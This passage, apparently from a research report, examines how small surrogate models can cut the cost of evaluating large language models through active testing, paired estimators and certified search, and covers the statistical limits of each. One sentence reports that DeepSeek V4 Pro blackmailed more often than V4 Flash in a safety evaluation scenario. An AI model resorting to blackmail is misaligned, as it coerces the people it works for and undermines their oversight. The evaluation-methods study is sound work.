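| Llama-3-8B | Mixtral-8×7B | 3,856 | 5,475 | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-67B | 4,735 | 6,452 | 27% |
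| Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-67B | 5,395 | 6,452 | 16% |

For both targets that had two surrogates, the newer surrogate, Llama-3-8B, saved about 10 points more. It is also the stronger model, so ability may matter more than generation. Model family made no visible difference, as Llama-3-8B saved as much on Qwen-2.5-72B as on the larger model from its own family. However, savings are hard to compare across targets because the targets also differ in accuracy.

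Only one experiment used a small model's own results in place of the target's. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B each continued 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations. With the small model's scores as stand-ins, the evaluation needed a median of 529 target scores, 29% fewer than the 745.5 needed with the standard e-process. This may slightly overstate the reduction, because the researchers chose one of the method's settings after trying five values on the same data.

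Here the selection depended only on the small model, so an evaluator could run the target on just the 529 chosen prompts. But saving about 217 target runs took 99,442 surrogate runs. Even at one eightieth of the target's price per run, the surrogate runs would cost as much as 1,243 target runs. The method would save money only if the pool were much smaller or the surrogate responses already existed.

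A more accurate surrogate would reduce the number of items needed by far more. In a test on MMLU with random selection and artificial surrogate scores, 7,348 items were needed when the scores were no better than a baseline guess, and 1,678 when their squared error was 80% lower.

### Letting a small model choose the items

Active testing uses the surrogate only to decide which items to evaluate. Suppose a pool has two items, and the target's losses on them (its penalties for wrong or unconfident answers) are 0.9 and 0.1. An evaluator who picks one item at random and doubles its loss estimates the total as 1.8 or 0.2. If the evaluator picks the first item with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, then divides the chosen item's loss by its probability, the estimate is the correct total of 1 either way. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so the surrogate predicts them. A poor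 prediction makes the estimate noisier but leaves it right on average.

Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each new label, which takes too much compute for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left the surrogate unchanged. They evaluated 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2 on four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labels. The squared error of the estimated loss was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random selection, sometimes as much as 80% lower, and 32% lower in the median case. Because this is squared error, random selection would need about 47% more labels to match a 32% reduction.

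The 7B surrogate also worked for the 70B target. It even worked when the researchers selected items using the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the target had to run only on those items. In a further test, they assumed that every item already had a label and that only running the target was expensive, as is usual when evaluating a frontier model on an existing benchmark. Selecting the items on which the surrogate had the highest loss beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

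The method failed in one case, when the 70B model was the surrogate for a 70B target on SST-2. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 136 items on which the target's loss was above 3, 67% were mislabeled, and removing all 136 solved the problem. A confident surrogate probably gives a mislabeled item a very low chance of selection. If the item is drawn anyway, the evaluator divides a large loss by a tiny probability, and that item dominates the estimate. The problem did not occur with the less capable 7B surrogate.

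An item that the proxy handles confidently but the target fails would have the same effect, and safety evaluators particularly want to find such items. *CELEUS* limits this effect by giving every remaining item at least 40% of the chance it would have under random selection.

Berrada and colleagues also tried an estimator that computes the target's loss by treating the surrogate's predicted labels as true. It did much worse in most comparisons when the surrogate was fixed and took little compute.

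### Proposing and certifying

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, turn this difference into a general rule. They study searches for good designs, such as new materials or neural networks, where a surrogate predicts the outcome of an expensive experiment. They distinguish proposing what to try next from certifying what to conclude and when to stop. They prove that the certified conclusions are correct with the stated confidence, however bad the surrogate is, if every conclusion depends only on true measurements, with intervals that stay valid throughout the search. A bad surrogate can still waste the budget.

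The next theorem shows that a procedure can certify the wrong candidate if it counts predictions as measurements. In the example, two candidates have true values 0 and 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 and 0. Each round, the procedure records another prediction for each candidate as if it were a measured result, and its confidence intervals narrow. If the half-width after k records is 1/√k, then after five rounds the interval for the worse candidate starts at 0.55 and the interval for the better one ends at 0.45. The procedure therefore certifies the worse candidate every time, without measuring either one. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all surrogates, but it does not prove that every procedure of this kind fails.

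An evaluator makes the same mistake by reporting a proxy's results with the proxy's own error bars. If the proxy fails 26% of 20,000 items and the target would fail 20%, the proxy's 95% interval runs from 25.4% to 26.6%. More proxy runs would narrow the interval around 26% without moving it toward 20%.

The paired estimator uses the proxy's scores in the final figure. This is consistent with the rule because, as Ma and Zhao note, their theorem does not exclude predictions that have been calibrated with true measurements. The proxy's average cancels out in expectation, so the proxy can't bias the result. This holds only if the evaluator draws the paired items at random or with known probabilities, and fixes the proxy's scores before seeing the target's results on those items. Pairing only the items where the target finished the task, for example, would introduce bias.

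In one of their experiments, a search for good settings of a machine-learning model, a well-trained surrogate reduced the real evaluations needed from 204 to 94. With a deliberately biased surrogate, the search was slower than random search for most of the budget, but it still recommended only settings it had measured. When the researchers relied on the biased surrogate without measuring its choice, it predicted a score of 0.43, but the chosen settings scored 0.34.

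Surrogates can save many more evaluations when the aim is to find examples rather than estimate an average. In a search among 15,625 neural-network designs, the researchers measured only the design that the surrogate ranked highest in each batch of 100. They found designs in the top 1% with one twenty-fifth of the evaluations that random search would need. When the 320 evaluations used to train and check the surrogate are included, finding 100 such designs took one fourteenth of the evaluations that random search would need.

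Evaluators could similarly search for prompts that trigger a rare behaviour by screening thousands of prompts on a proxy and running the target on the most suspicious. Any failure the target then produces is a real finding. But if it produces none, evaluators can't apply the 3/n bound to the original collection of prompts, because the n prompts run on the target were not a random sample of it. The proxy may also have ranked the dangerous prompts low.

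### New experiments still need the target

Paired evaluation requires target runs for every new experiment, because a correction from an earlier experiment can't be reused. DeepSeek V4 Pro blackmailed 4 percentage points more often than V4 Flash on the standard prompt, but applying that correction to the prompt with the safety instruction would have underestimated V4 Pro's rate by 50 points.

A new score is easier to add than a new prompt, because a judge can apply it to the stored responses to the paired items. But the method needs a score for each item and gives only the average of that score. The proxy's other responses still cannot be used as examples of how the target behaves. Predicting a benchmark score from cached responses has the same limit, but here the target's own results correct the prediction. A certificate of closeness, by contrast, would let the evaluator use the proxy alone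 for any score on the certified features and prompts.

In a simulation, the smallest scored unit may be a whole run. The evaluator can start the proxy's run and the target's run from the same conditions, but if the runs soon diverge by chance, their outcomes will be only weakly correlated and the proxy will add little to the evaluation of the target.

The proxy also helps less when the evaluator is estimating the effect of a change. Chlenski and colleagues found a mean r² of 0.092 for the effects of new system prompts. At that value, even an unlimited number of proxy runs would reduce the standard error of the estimated effect by only about 5%.

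Testing 50 versions of the instructions on the coding tasks, with 400 target sessions for each, therefore costs $32,500 ($20,000 for the target and $12,500 for the proxy), instead of $1 million for the frontier model alone.
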